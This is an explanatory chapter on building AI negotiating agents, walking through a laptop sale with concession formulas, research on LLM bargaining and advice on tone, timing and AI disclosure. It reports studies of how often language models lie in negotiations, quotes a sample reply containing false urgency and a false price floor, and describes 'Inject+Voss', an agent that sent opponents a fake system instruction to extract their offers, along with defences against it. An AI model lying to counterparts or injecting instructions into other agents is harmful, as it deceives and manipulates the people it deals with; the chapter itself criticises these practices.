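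Some people don't know what they want until they have talked about it. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, a traveller asked for the cheapest flight that met their preferences but didn't say what those preferences were. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recorded a $280 Southwest flight in its first reply. The traveller turned out to want American Airlines and lounge access, and the test didn't allow the model to change its choice, so it scored zero. Most other models recorded the right flight. Choosing the cheapest flight was a reasonable reading of the request, but it was risky to record it before learning the traveller's preferences.

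In a negotiation, the buyer might learn halfway through that the school's technician is leaving, and start to care about the warranty. The Bayesian update above assumes that the buyer's values stay the same, so it would treat the new remarks as conflicting with the old ones and could take several messages to adjust. The agent can let old evidence fade, for example by moving its estimate a tenth of the way back towards 50 percent after each exchange. The 73 percent would then fall to about 67 percent after three exchanges with no new evidence, and dropping the second year would be a toss-up again. This wastes good information when the buyer's values haven't changed. If the buyer says outright that something has changed, the agent should discard the earlier remarks that no longer apply and start again from the new one.

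## Choosing the reply: accept, concede or trade one term for another

Once the agent has estimated what each term is worth to the school, it can decide how to answer "350, and we need them sooner." It can accept, lower its demands, or propose a different mix of terms that is worth the same to the dealer. The alternating-offers protocol allows all of these moves but doesn't specify how to choose between them, so designers of bargaining software add their own decision rules. The same rules work for email if the agent can turn each message into packages of terms and assign them values.

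### When to accept

The usual rule is to accept an offer that is worth at least as much to the principal as what the agent would ask for next. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) builds this rule into a model of software agents that trade services, such as credit checks for British Telecom. When an offer arrives, the agent prepares its counteroffer and scores both. It accepts the offer if that scores higher and otherwise sends the counteroffer. Once its deadline has passed, it ends the talks.

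Suppose the agent is about to propose a package that nets the dealer €337 per laptop. If the buyer's €350 offer comes with two-week delivery and a one-year warranty, it nets €340, and the agent should accept once the buyer has confirmed those terms. If the offer includes the two-year warranty carried over in the deal record, it nets €325, and the agent should counter.

Some agents instead compare the offer with their own last proposal. ASTRA, by Kwon and colleagues, accepts only offers that score at least as well as that proposal. In the laptop sale, the agent's last offer netted €350, so this rule would make it turn down €340 and then ask for only €337.

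### A target that falls with time

The acceptance rule is only as good as the agent's next demand. The simplest way to set that demand is to let the target fall from the opening value to the floor as a deadline approaches. In a slightly simplified form, the formula used by Faratin and colleagues is:

target = start − (start − floor) × (t/T)^(1/β)

Here t is the current round, T is the last round, and β sets the shape of the curve. Suppose the dealer wants an answer within six working days and the agent counts each day as a round. Its opening offer netted €365 and its floor is €300. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 2:

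Round 3: 365 − 65 × (3/6)² = €348.75

Round 4: 365 − 65 × (4/6)² = €336.11

The agent's second offer, which netted €350, fits round 3. The agent answers the buyer's message in round 4, so its target is now €336.

| Target in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | €363 | €358 | €349 | €336 | €320 | €300 |
| β = 1 | €354 | €343 | €333 | €322 | €311 | €300 |
| β = 2 | €338 | €327 | €319 | €312 | €306 | €300 |

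An agent with β below 1 holds firm and concedes late, which negotiation researchers call a Boulware strategy. An agent with β above 1 makes most of its concessions early and is called a conceder. β also affects which offers the agent accepts. If the buyer's €350 offer includes two weeks and two years, and so is worth €325 to the dealer, an agent with β = 1 would accept it in round 4, while one with β = 0.5 would counter. A day later, the firmer agent's target would be €320, and it would accept the same offer. Faratin and colleagues point out that an offer can become acceptable over time without any change in its terms.

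They also set the deadline later when more parties are negotiating with the agent and earlier when the exchanges get longer. A dealer with three schools asking about the same laptops, for example, has less reason to hurry.

Their agents calculate a concession for each term separately, so the price, the delivery time and the warranty would each move towards its worst acceptable value. In the laptop sale, it is better to apply the formula to the dealer's total net. The agent can then calculate how much it can give up and choose which term to give it on.

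The weakness of a schedule like this is that a buyer who does nothing gets a better offer every day. By the last round, the agent would accept €300, which leaves the dealer no better off than selling to the trade buyer.

### Matching the person's concessions

An agent can avoid rewarding silence by conceding only as much as the person does, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Faratin and colleagues describe versions that copy the other side's last concession as a percentage or as an absolute amount, and one that averages several past concessions. The absolute version adds a small random amount to each move, which can help break a deadlock.

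Suppose the agent asks €362 for two weeks and two years, and the buyer raises the school's offer for those terms from €350 to €355. Matching that concession by percentage lowers the agent's price to 362 × 350/355, or about €356.90, while matching it by amount lowers the price to €357. The choice hardly matters when the asking price and the offer are this close.

The agent can compare offers by price alone only while the other terms stay the same. If the buyer goes up €5 but also asks for one-week delivery, the dealer gains €5 on price and loses €10 on delivery, so the move isn't a concession. The agent should measure each move by its effect on the dealer's net.

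Matching also needs at least two offers from the person, and the school has made only one, so an agent has to start with a schedule and add matching later. Faratin and colleagues combine the two in a weighted average, with weights that can change during the negotiation. In round 5, for example, the schedule would give a target of €320. If the buyer had just conceded €5 and the agent's last offer netted €337, matching would give €332. With three times as much weight on the schedule as on matching, the agent would aim for €323.

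Matching has the opposite weakness to the schedule. If each side waits for the other to move, the talks stall even though a deal was available. The schedule guarantees that the agent will eventually make a better offer, so combining the two is safer than using either alone.

### How people concede

The eBay negotiations in which patient buyers got lower prices also show how people concede. Each side could make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) reports that buyers opened at 61 percent of the listed price on average. Sellers accepted a third of first offers, countered 27 percent and declined the rest, and 45 percent of the exchanges ended in a sale.

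Concessions by one side tend to bring concessions from the other. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, call this "reciprocal gradualism" and write that it is hard to explain with existing theory. Sellers who barely moved often ended up with no deal. When sellers accepted the buyer's second offer, they had come down by about $13 and buyers had gone up by about $12. When sellers rejected that offer, they had come down by less than $6 and buyers had gone up by $14. This doesn't prove that a larger concession would have saved those sales, because those sellers may have had higher minimum prices.

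Backus and colleagues also found that the average concession stayed about the same size from one offer to the next. With β = 0.5, the agent's concessions instead grow from less than €2 in the first round to almost €20 in the last, and a buyer who notices this has good reason to wait. With β = 1, the agent concedes about €11 each round, so it behaves more like people do but gives up more in the early rounds.

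People also like to split the difference. About 7 percent of the eBay offers were almost exactly halfway between the last two offers, and the other side accepted these 5 to 10 percentage points more often than their generosity alone would predict. According to Backus and Tadelis, an offer that goes 55 percent of the way toward the other side's last offer is less likely to succeed than one that goes 50 percent, even though it is better for the person receiving it. They add that the halfway point depends only on what the two sides have asked for, so people can gain from this habit by opening with an extreme offer. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same pattern in seven settings, including used cars, insurance claims for injuries and auto rickshaw rides.

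In the laptop sale, the halfway point between €365 and €350 is €357.50. At that price with two-week delivery, the dealer would net €332.50 with a two-year warranty, which is below the target, or €347.50 with a one-year warranty, which is comfortably above it. But the eBay buyers and sellers negotiated only the price. A school's buyer who sees that the agent has met halfway on price by cutting a year of warranty may not think the offer is fair.

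### Packages worth the same to the dealer

With a target of €336.11, the agent can propose any package that nets at least €337, in whole euros. The table shows a price that does this for each of the nine combinations of delivery and warranty, with the school's surplus in brackets.

| Price that nets €337 | One-year warranty | Two-year warranty | Three-year warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | €337 (€53) | €352 (€48) | €372 (€33) |
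| Two weeks | €347 (€73) | €362 (€68) | €382 (€53) |
| One week | €357 (€68) | €372 (€63) | €392 (€48) |

All nine packages are equally good for the dealer, but the school's surplus ranges from €33 to €73. An agent that picks the package best for the person makes agreement more likely without making its principal worse off. If it asks €347 for two weeks and one year instead of €362 for two weeks and two years, the school is €5 better off.

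The agent can't see the figures in brackets, so it can either rely on its estimate of the school's values or offer both packages: "We can deliver in two weeks for €347 with a one-year warranty, or €362 with two years." The €15 difference is what the second year costs the dealer, so a buyer will choose the longer warranty only if the extra year is worth more than €15 to them. Whichever package they choose is therefore the better one for the two sides together. If the agent charged €20 for the second year, a buyer who valued it at €17 would turn it down, although the dealer could have provided it for €15.

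By offering both packages, the agent also avoids having to ask the buyer separately about priorities. The dealer nets €337 either way, so the school gets the gain from choosing the right warranty. The dealer gets a better chance of a sale and learns which warranty the buyer prefers. If the buyer writes "The one-year deal, but at 340", the agent can stop offering the longer warranty and bargain only over the price.

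The buyer might also try to combine the best parts of both offers by writing "347 with the two-year warranty," which nets the dealer €322. According to the deal record, the buyer had already offered €350 for the same terms, so this is a step backwards. An agent that followed only the schedule would still accept it in round 5, when its target is €320. An agent that also matched concessions would hold firm for longer, because the new offer contains no concession to match.

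The €347 price is below the €350 the buyer has already named, so if the buyer never cared about the second year of warranty, the agent is giving away €3 per laptop, or €120 on the order. It could instead offer €350 with one year or €365 with two, and net €340 either way. Both prices are easy to defend because €350 is the buyer's own and €365 is the agent's last offer. But a buyer who expected a two-year warranty for €350 would see the shorter one as a cut with nothing in return. Since the deal record assumes that the buyer expected two years, a small discount is reasonable, though a dealer with plenty of other customers might prefer the higher pair.

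### Letting code choose the offer

An agent built on a language model can let the model choose the offer or have ordinary code choose it. In the second design, the model only reads the person's message and words the reply.

In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (2024), Xia and colleagues found that language models bargained poorly as buyers, and they introduced an early version called OG-Narrator. Code generated each price the buyer offered, and a language model wrote the message around it. This raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from about 27 to 89 percent. The two sides bargained only over price, so the code had to concede sensibly but did not have to trade one term for another.

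The simulated bargainer in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) works similarly. Code chooses an action and a price, then a language model writes the message, with instructions to repeat the exact price and add no new information.

ASTRA extends the idea to several terms. Kwon and colleagues tested it on the same kind of campsite negotiation as in the study of preference rankings, with each side scoring points for the packages it gets. The agent works as follows:

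1. Early on, it asks what the other side wants most. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that the other side's priorities are the opposite of its own.
2. It accepts an offer that scores at least as well as its own latest proposal. It walks away if the other side makes no concession for three turns, or twice offers less than the agent's outside option despite a warning.
3. Otherwise, it compares the other side's last two offers. If the other side now asks for fewer points than before, the agent classes it as generous, and if it asks for more, as greedy. The agent also judges whether the latest offer is fair, for example because the two scores are within four points of each other.
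4. A language model uses these judgements to set two numbers: a cap on the agent's own score, and a value λ between 0 and 1 that controls how much the other side's score counts.
5. A linear programming solver, a standard tool for finding the best combination within fixed limits, looks for the division that gives the highest value of (agent's score) + (1 − λ) × (other side's score) under the cap. It repeats this with nearby values of λ and lower caps to produce a list of candidates.
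6. A language model plays the part of the other side and rates how acceptable each candidate is. The agent also ranks the candidates by how well they fit one of nine bargaining tactics. It combines the two ratings and sends the best candidate.

The fifth step would find the right trade in the laptop sale. If the cap is €337 net, all nine packages in the table give the dealer the same score, so the solver picks the one with the highest estimated value to the school. With the earlier estimates, that is two weeks and a one-year warranty. If λ were exactly 1, the solver would ignore the school's score and the nine packages would tie, so it could equally propose a three-year warranty at €382. In Kwon and colleagues' simulations, the language model set λ at about 0.9 against greedy opponents and 0.3 against generous ones. A λ of 0.9 still breaks the tie, so the agent can be tough about its own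 share without wasting value.

The simulations put the agent against a language model with ordinary negotiating instructions, 100 times for each version. Both sides used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | Without ASTRA | With ASTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's points per agreed deal | 20.75 | 24.31 |
| Other side's points per agreed deal | 16.83 | 14.50 |
| Negotiations that ended without a deal | 4% | 16% |
| Agent's points, counting failures | 20.12 | 21.22 |
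| Other side's points, counting failures | 16.36 | 12.98 |

Most of ASTRA's gain disappears after counting the failed negotiations. It earned its side 1.1 extra points on average and lowered the other side's score by 3.4. Negotiations failed 35 percent of the time against opponents instructed to be fair and 85 percent of the time against greedy ones. The failures came from the walk-away rule in the second step, so a dealer could keep the solver and relax that rule, and probably should if they hope to sell to the school again next year.

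Six negotiation experts rated individual replies on how well they served the agent's goal, and gave ASTRA 2.91 out of 4 and the ordinary language model 1.98. No people negotiated with ASTRA, and Kwon and colleagues list testing it with people as the next step.

Code can also choose an offer by weighing the gain if the other side accepts against the chance of a refusal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program of this kind in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips without chatting. Most colours were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. The program began with all the possible values, ruled out those that conflicted with the trades people accepted or rejected, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

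For the laptops, suppose the agent is deciding between €347 and €357 for two weeks and a one-year warranty, and expects to end up with €320 net if the buyer refuses. It puts the chance of acceptance at 60 percent for the lower price and 40 percent for the higher one:

€347: 0.6 × €337 + 0.4 × €320 = €330.20

€357: 0.4 × €347 + 0.6 × €320 = €330.80

The higher price comes out 60 cents ahead, which is far less than the likely error in the two percentages. Without good records of how past buyers responded, the agent might as well follow a schedule.

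Groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the highest possible joint gain, more than groups of people or language models. They did so by proposing trades that favoured themselves, which the other players often rejected. A rejection in this game used up one of nine turns. A school's buyer who receives a greedy offer may go elsewhere, so the same tactics could do worse by email.

### Why language models give too much away

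Agents that let a language model choose the reply tend to concede without getting anything in return, even when they know what the other side wants. Cosentino and colleagues had copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each condition and scored each side's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

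| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is very unlikely to arise by chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, but there is no sign that the seller benefited.

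The models had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning the models wrote before each offer and found that, by the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers had identified the other side's main priorities with over 70 percent accuracy. The sellers used this knowledge to please the buyer. They moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, usually without improving their position on the terms they cared about most. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was, on average, within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. In the laptop sale, this would be like granting two-week delivery and a third year of warranty without raising the price.

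The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much the two sides cared about price. If this holds for a selling agent, its opening figure matters more than anything it learns later, so the agent makes poor use of the conversation.

An explicit trade format did not improve results when Cosentino and colleagues tested one. Both sides had to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Informed agents then failed to agree 20 percent of the time, up from 13 percent, and their deals were no closer to the best possible ones. The increase in failures may be noise, because the failure rate when neither side had any information was 13 percent in one of the two experiments and 5 percent in the other. A model can write down a sensible trade and still be wrong about what each part is worth, or abandon the trade on the next turn. Code that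 calculates the dealer's net for every package avoids the first mistake, and a target that carries over between rounds makes the second less likely.

Telling a model to think about the other side has worked better in simpler settings. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that an explicit prompt to reason about the opponent substantially improved a model acting as a buyer. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a related method that shows the model a score for its bargaining so that it can improve. The paper focuses on buyers and lists a version for sellers as an important next step.

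Qian and colleagues found a similar tendency to concede in other models. In the medium-difficulty version of the chip game, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent of the possible joint gain and groups of people 59 percent. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, while the models sometimes offered up to five chips for each one they wanted, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. People and models never played together, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would have taken from such a generous opponent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4o, at 42 to 45 percent across the versions of the game.

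*LLM Rationalis?* compares how people and four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, each bargaining with a copy of itself, typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. Some of the models playing sellers revealed their minimum early, despite instructions not to.

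The results changed little, or in odd directions, when the researchers gave one side a stronger outside option or more time. They take this as evidence that the models ignored bargaining power, but the instructions may partly explain it. The prompts for these scenarios gave the buyer a target price of $225,000, exactly the seller's minimum, so a buyer that kept proposing $225,000 was following its instructions. The language models in the trials by Deng and colleagues made a related mistake by treating their minimum price as a target. An agent's instructions should state the minimum price and the current target separately, and code should supply the target for each round.

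These were small or older models, and newer ones lose less. Liang and Xu tested models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on supply contracts. Their flagship agents reached 98.3 percent efficiency, and the basic ones 87.7 percent. Those contracts had two terms and a precisely defined profit for each side, so finding the best deal was mostly a calculation. A car sale with ten terms is harder, and Cosentino and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1 as in Qwen3.

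Training can also change how a model bargains. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned to sell through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

| Seller | Share of available gain | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| After training | 70% | 82.8% | 0% |

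The tests resembled the training scenarios, so the model may do less well with unfamiliar buyers. Meta's Llama 3.3, a much larger model without this training, sold below cost 36 percent of the time. A dealer could prevent that mistake with a few lines of code and no training. Deciding how much to ask above cost is harder, and for that the trained model, which improved from 5 to 70 percent, is a serious alternative to a fixed schedule.

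## Wording and timing the reply

The agent in the laptop sale has decided to offer €347 per laptop with delivery in two weeks and a one-year warranty. The price is €3 less than the buyer offered, so a buyer who reads the offer quickly may think the agent has made a mistake, or may accept without noticing that the warranty has dropped from two years to one.

### What a reply should contain

Here is a poor way to make the offer:

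> Thanks so much for your message! Unfortunately, €350 doesn't work for us, but I have great news: I can do €347 with two-week delivery and a one-year warranty. That's the absolute lowest we can go, and another school is about to take them, so let me know today!

The agent turns down €350 and then asks for less, without explaining that its earlier offers included a second year of warranty. The last sentence contains two lies, since the dealer could accept much less and no other school wants the laptops.

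A better reply makes the same offer:

> Thank you for your offer. I understand you'd like to pay €350 per laptop and need them in less than four weeks. We can deliver all 40 in two weeks. €350 is less than we're looking for with the two-year warranty from our last offer. With a one-year warranty, we can do €347 per laptop, or €13,880 in total, which is €18 per laptop less than our last offer. You can keep the second year of warranty for an extra €15 per laptop. Does this suit you? If so, I'll send the full terms for you to confirm. If two weeks is too late, what date do you need them by? I'm an AI assistant selling on behalf of the dealer. If you'd rather talk to a person, you can call our sales desk.

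The agent first restates what it understood so that the buyer can correct it. It then accepts the request for faster delivery, names the one term it wants to change, and gives the reason. It mentions the €18 because a buyer focused on their own €350 may not notice the dealer's concession, and the eBay data suggest that concessions tend to bring concessions in return. It ends by telling the buyer how to accept, how to keep the longer warranty, and what to do if the delivery date doesn't work.

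Zhu and colleagues' scoring guide in PieArena includes many of the same elements. They used a language model to rate each side's suitability for repeat business. Negotiators could gain points for explaining changes of position, proposing explicit trades, acknowledging the other side's constraints and setting out next steps. They could lose points for evasive answers, unexplained changes and false urgency. The ratings correlated fairly well with those of two human readers (0.73, where 1 is perfect). The guide reflects what the researchers consider good conduct, so it isn't evidence that buyers accept such replies more often.

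If a language model writes the message, code should compare every price, date and warranty in the draft with the chosen offer before sending it. Otherwise the model might add something that sounds helpful but isn't in the offer, such as free collection of the old laptops.

### How people treat an AI counterpart

People bargain somewhat differently when they know the other side is software. Fu and colleagues measured this in an experiment in Osaka with 78 participants, mostly students, in three groups of 26. Each participant played ten rounds with changing partners and roles. In each round, the two sides had three offers to split 100 points. Each rejection cut the first player's points to 60 percent of their previous value and the second player's to 40 percent.

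One group bargained with other people. Another bargained with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive the agent's points. The last group also bargained with the agent, but each participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid what an agent had earned against someone else. The points a participant left to the agent could therefore be paid to another person. The researchers didn't point this out, to avoid influencing people, but participants generally understood the rule.

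| | Other side was a person | Other side was an agent | Agent's earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer made by people | 41.7 points | 38.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Even splits proposed, out of 130 first offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| First offers below 50 points that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the agent about 3.5 points less than they offered another person. They still offered far more than the 16 points that a purely selfish first player should, in theory, offer. Knowing that a person might benefit made no real difference to their offers.

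The agent nearly always opened by offering 40 points. People rejected its unfair offers less often when somebody might get its earnings (3 times in 126) than when nobody would (18 times in 129). Fu and colleagues suggest that rejecting an unfair offer is less appealing when it could cost another person money. Their test for this difference treats every decision as independent, although each participant made about five. A few stubborn people could account for many of the 18 rejections, so the published p-value (below 0.001) overstates the strength of the evidence.

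Participants also reported less anger and disappointment when they bargained with the agent. They were less likely to report retaliating against unfair offers and slightly more likely to report probing for the lowest amount the other side would take. The school's buyer may therefore worry less about seeming rude and test the agent's limit more freely than a salesperson's.

The dealer's agent most resembles the agent whose earnings could go to a person, because the dealer keeps the money. It therefore has a reason to mention whom it works for, as the better reply does. But the effect could be smaller in a real sale, since people may care less about a company's profit than about another participant's pay.

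Other experiments have found more resistance to AI. According to Fu and colleagues, Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many people preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money, and Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Offering the buyer a human contact is an easy way to reduce the risk of losing a sale for this reason.

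People may also trust an algorithm's prices too much. In *Bargaining with algorithms*, Shen and Jin (2024) ran five studies of negotiations in which the other side was a business or another consumer, and found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when they bargained with an algorithm because they believed it calculated precisely and knew the market well. If this holds for the laptops, a buyer might answer an AI's €365 with €355 instead of €350.

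The belief is mistaken in this case. The agent's €365 came from a formula that lowers the dealer's target over time, so it is weak evidence of what refurbished laptops usually sell for. A dealer could exploit the belief with a phrase such as "our system has calculated a fair price". Shen and Jin found that the effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, and that casting doubt on whether the AI is infallible reduced this disparity. Calling the price "our offer" at least doesn't encourage the mistake.

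### Tone

The largest study of tone comes from a competition in which AI agents bargained with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues asked 278 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer or the price of an item such as a chair.

GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own interests, and an agent could be both warm and dominant.

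Warm agents got better results overall because they reached a deal more often. They asked more questions, said thank you more and used more positive language. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones when there were several terms to settle. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but they had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

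MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. The creator of "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, but it didn't gain much because other agents often walked away. The creator of "Therapist 2.0" told it to build rapport above all else, then use what it had learned to get as much value as possible. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

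These results may not carry over to a sale with a human buyer. Every counterpart in the competition was a language model, and such models often give in easily. Models also rated how satisfied each side was, and in a validation study their ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with people's, accounting for about a third of the variation in human ratings. The competition also didn't assign tone at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways.

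Evidence on whether warmth helps human negotiators is mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite one study in which a warm style led to worse financial results in bargaining over a fixed gain, and another in which negotiators who showed positive emotion closed more deals and won more concessions. They also say there is mixed evidence on whether people respond to warmth from an AI as they would to warmth from a person.

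Vaccaro and Curhan propose testing this by varying an agent's warmth and dominance separately, in small steps, and comparing how people and other agents respond. Software suits such experiments because it can stay friendly towards a hostile buyer, which human negotiators find hard to do for long. The paper is a research plan and reports no new experiments.

According to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan also expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep talking even to someone rude. The school can buy its laptops elsewhere, so the dealer has good reason to be polite.

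If code chooses the offer, the agent's friendly tone can't lower the price. The agent can thank the buyer, acknowledge that the school needs the laptops soon and ask about the date while keeping the price at €347. The poor reply is cheerful too, but its exclamation marks don't help the buyer decide. Making the agent look more human may not help either. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Sondern and colleagues (2025) in which people expected to trust an AI counterpart less than a human one, even when the AI had an avatar.

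### Pace

An agent can answer a counteroffer within a second, but this may put people off, just as NegoChat's proposals in quick succession did. There is little direct research on why, but a person who spent ten minutes writing a counteroffer may feel that the agent hasn't considered it. If the agent accepts at once, the person may conclude that they should have asked for more.

Research on bargaining between people suggests that timing also affects how eager someone seems. Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues studied more than 26 million eBay negotiations in *Optimizing Counteroffers* (2025). Buyers who waited longer after an item was listed to make their first offer paid less, and their negotiations were less likely to fail. The researchers suggest that sellers see a late offer as a sign that the buyer is less eager or that few other people want the item.

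The eBay data can't separate these explanations from simpler ones. The researchers measured time from the listing, and the average was 34 days, so many buyers probably hadn't seen the item until shortly before they made an offer. A seller who has waited a month for a buyer also has good reason to take less. But a controlled experiment with 213 people also found that later counteroffers helped buyers, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

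Neither study involved AI. A buyer who knows that the other side is software expects fast replies, so a quick one is probably a weaker sign of how eager the dealer is. The agent could reasonably answer factual questions immediately and pause briefly before making a new offer, perhaps for half a minute in a chat or a few minutes by email. Waiting a day would be a poor tactic with a buyer who needs the laptops soon.

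The agent shouldn't invent a reason for the pause, such as needing a manager's approval. If it does need approval, it can say so.

Rapid repeat offers are riskier than fast replies because they can cost the dealer money. If the agent made a new offer each day the buyer didn't reply, based on its falling target, the price would drop from €347 to €330 and then to €310, leaving the dealer no surplus.

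The agent can lower its target without telling the buyer. If the buyer doesn't reply, it can send one reminder that repeats the same offer and asks whether anything is unclear. It should make a better offer only when the buyer replies, or once, shortly before the dealer's deadline, when the alternative is to sell to the trade buyer.

### Silence, false claims and their price

An agent can keep its floor secret without lying about it. The table shows some things it might write to the school's buyer.

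| Statement | Honest? |
|---|---|
| "I'd rather not discuss our minimum price." | Yes |
| "€350 with a two-year warranty is less than we're looking for." | Yes, since it nets €325 and the target is €336 |
| "€347 is the lowest we can go." | No, since the floor allows €310 on these terms |
| "The second year of warranty costs us €15." | Yes |
| "The second year of warranty costs us €30." | No |
| "We have another buyer." | True but misleading, since the trade buyer would pay only €300 |
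| "Another school has offered €360." | No |

Zhu and colleagues made a similar distinction when they measured how often language models lie in negotiations. They counted a statement as a lie if the model stated as fact something it had invented, such as a boss's refusal, or something false about its own limits, its alternatives or the rules. Opinions, vague remarks such as "budget is tight" and arithmetic mistakes didn't count. GPT-5 judged the statements, using each side's private instructions as the record of what was true.

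Thirteen models bargained with each other, sometimes over price alone and sometimes over several terms. The table shows lies per 100 messages for eight of them, without extra scaffolding.

| Model | Price only | Several terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 23 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | 47 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 48 |
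| Grok 4 | 21 | 7 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 12 | 3 |

Most models lied more when price was the only thing being negotiated. Zhu and colleagues explain that a negotiator with nothing else to trade has to rely on claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check. Gemini 3 Pro lied less in price-only negotiations, so a dealer would have to test its own model on its own kind of sale.

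The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-5's lie counts had a correlation of 0.76 with those of two human readers, but a panel of eight models often disagreed about what was a lie. On average, OpenAI's models counted about six more lies per 100 messages when they judged other OpenAI models, so the figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may be slightly too high. The rates also depend on the instructions. With scaffolding that tracked the negotiation and planned each move, Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate fell from 27 to 19 lies per 100 messages, while GPT-4.1's rose from 33 to 46.

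Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 agreements over several terms and found that models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly better deals. One more lie per message than the opponent went with about 3.2 percentage points more of the joint surplus, and a more typical difference in lying (one standard deviation) went with 1.9 points more. On the laptop sale's €110 joint surplus, 1.9 points would be about €2 per laptop, or €82 on the whole order.

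Even this small gain may be overstated. The analysis leaves out failed negotiations, so it can't show whether lies also drove some opponents away. The opponents were models, and they had no chance to discover the lies later.

The study also doesn't measure how lying affects a negotiator's reputation. The model that rated each negotiator's suitability for repeat business was given only the conversation, so it could not detect a false claim that nobody challenged. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were among the four best-rated models despite having some of the highest lie rates. Negotiators with better ratings than their opponents got a slightly smaller share of the gain. Good conduct may therefore slightly reduce a negotiator's share in a single deal, and any reward would have to come from later deals.

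At €347, the sale earns the dealer €1,480 more than the trade buyer would pay. If the school would otherwise place the same order next year, then by a rough calculation a lie worth €82 pays off only if it has less than about a 6 percent chance of losing the dealer that order. A buyer who is told that the last 40 laptops are about to go to another school, and sees them still for sale a week later, may well not come back. In many legal systems, a buyer can also cancel a contract they signed because of a deliberate lie.

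One agent in the competition, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to best and final. According to an early analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, it claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4 percent for opponents' satisfaction.

A human buyer could try the same trick on the dealer's agent. The simplest defence is to keep the floor in the code and out of the language model's instructions, so the model can't reveal it. Even then, the model can write "this is the lowest we can go", so the dealer should also give it a short list of approved facts. Before the agent sends a message, a check should remove any claim about limits, costs or other buyers that isn't on the list.

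### Telling the person that the agent is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people, such as an agent negotiating with a buyer, so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI. The only general exception is when this would be obvious from the circumstances to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A fluent email signed "Anna from sales" clearly doesn't make it obvious.

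The Act requires clear notice no later than the first interaction. In the laptop sale, the notice therefore belongs in the agent's opening email, which offered €380. Repeating it in later messages, as the better reply does, is useful if a colleague at the school takes over the conversation.

The system's provider must design it this way. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A dealer that builds its own agent on top of a language model would probably count as a provider. A dealer that buys a finished negotiating service should check that the notice is there and leave it switched on.

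The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this duty applies. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a dealer with a turnover of €2 million could face a fine of up to €60,000.

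## Limits, approval and the moment a deal binds

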